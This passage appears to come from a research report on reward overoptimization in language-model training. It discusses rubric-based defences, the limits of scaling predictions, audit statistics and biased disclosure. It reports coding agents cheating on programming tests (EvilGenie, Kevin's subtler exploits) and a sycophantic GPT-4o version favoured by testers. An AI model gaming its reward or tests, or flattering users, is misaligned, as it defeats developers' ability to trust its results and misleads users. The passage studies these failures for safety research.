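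Some proposed remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and correcting the rubric's defects before training, and contrasts it with Rubric Dropout, which omits a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. Like retraining a reward model, both methods change the target to make its flaws harder to exploit, but neither uses new human comparisons.

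### Predictions that need new tests

Some of the mathematics carries over unchanged. The formula for the KL distance of best-of-n depends only on how responses rank, as long as ties are rare. Ties are common with a pass-or-fail test, so the formula gives only an upper bound there. The ceiling of σ√(2·KL) holds for any reward with light enough tails.

The empirical predictions apply less readily to test-based rewards. Gao and colleagues fitted d(α − βd) and d(α − β log d) to learned scores that have no maximum, so there is no reason to expect the same curves when the reward is a test result. A test suite has no parameters or training data, so the benefit of larger reward models and more comparisons has no direct equivalent there. More tests or a larger grader would presumably help, but someone would have to measure how much. The predicted gain of βd log k from retraining depends on a fitted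 β, so a developer cannot use it to estimate how much tightening a check halfway through a run would help.

The prediction about policy size is especially uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited a reward model about as much as a smaller one when both had moved the same distance from their initial policies. In *Kevin*, the more capable model exploited the reward less, apparently because it could earn it legitimately more often. On tasks that were still too hard, it used a subtler exploit.

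*EvilGenie* (2025), a study from outside the companies, measured how often three proprietary coding agents and several other models cheated on programming problems. More capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less, but across all models there was no significant trend over time. The study could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. Cheating was far more common on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of those, compared with 145 unambiguous ones. Tests like this can check a developer's claims about a finished model, but they cannot identify which reward or stage of training led it to cheat.

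### What the published record hides

Even for ordinary preference rewards, published accounts are a biased sample. Companies mostly describe models they released, so runs that collapsed usually go unreported. DeepSeek's section on unsuccessful attempts is an exception, though it cautions that these failures do not prove the methods unworkable. Such sections reduce the bias, but developers still choose which failures to include.

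Stopping a run early is good practice, but it also prevents developers from observing overoptimization. Under the synthetic formula for reinforcement learning, a developer who stops at 70% of the distance to the peak gets 95% of the possible gain and never sees a decline. If companies usually stop around there, their reports would contain almost no examples of overoptimization even if the synthetic curve described every run perfectly. A record of steady improvement is therefore weak evidence against the curve. To test it, a developer would have to continue some runs well past the point where they are useful.

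When a developer does report a change in quality, the change usually has several possible causes. In R1's final stage, DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards, and it also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied responses are, from 1 to 0.7. The large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The same problem applies to the successive versions of Llama 2 and to the GPT-4o update. Developers can isolate a cause, as DeepSeek did for the language reward by comparing runs with and without it, though on a much smaller model.

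The reliability of a statement that no exploitation occurred depends on how thoroughly the developer looked. If an auditor checks 300 random responses and finds no exploits, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1%. At that rate, 205,000 responses would contain about 2,000 exploits for training to reinforce. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every exploit. Xiaomi reported confirmed cheating in under 2% of attempts, but if its grader caught only half of the cases, the actual rate could have been close to 4%. Meta stated that it had observed no divergence in Llama 2 but gave neither a sample size nor a detection rate, so readers cannot make even a rough estimate of what it might have missed.

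Developers have reasons to leave these things out. Reward designs, preference data and prompts are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, and a detailed description of an exploit could help someone manipulate a grader still in use. A developer that is open in one area may also disclose little in another. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its reward hacking, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company 0 on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

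A company can also reply that it doesn't need to know the whole curve, because people can judge the final candidate directly before release. Such testing should catch reward-model error, since human testers will be disappointed by a policy that scores well only on the reward model. It is less reliable for label–intent mismatch. If testers share the labelers' preferences or have too little time to notice a problem, they will repeat the labelers' mistake, as OpenAI found when A/B tests favored the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.
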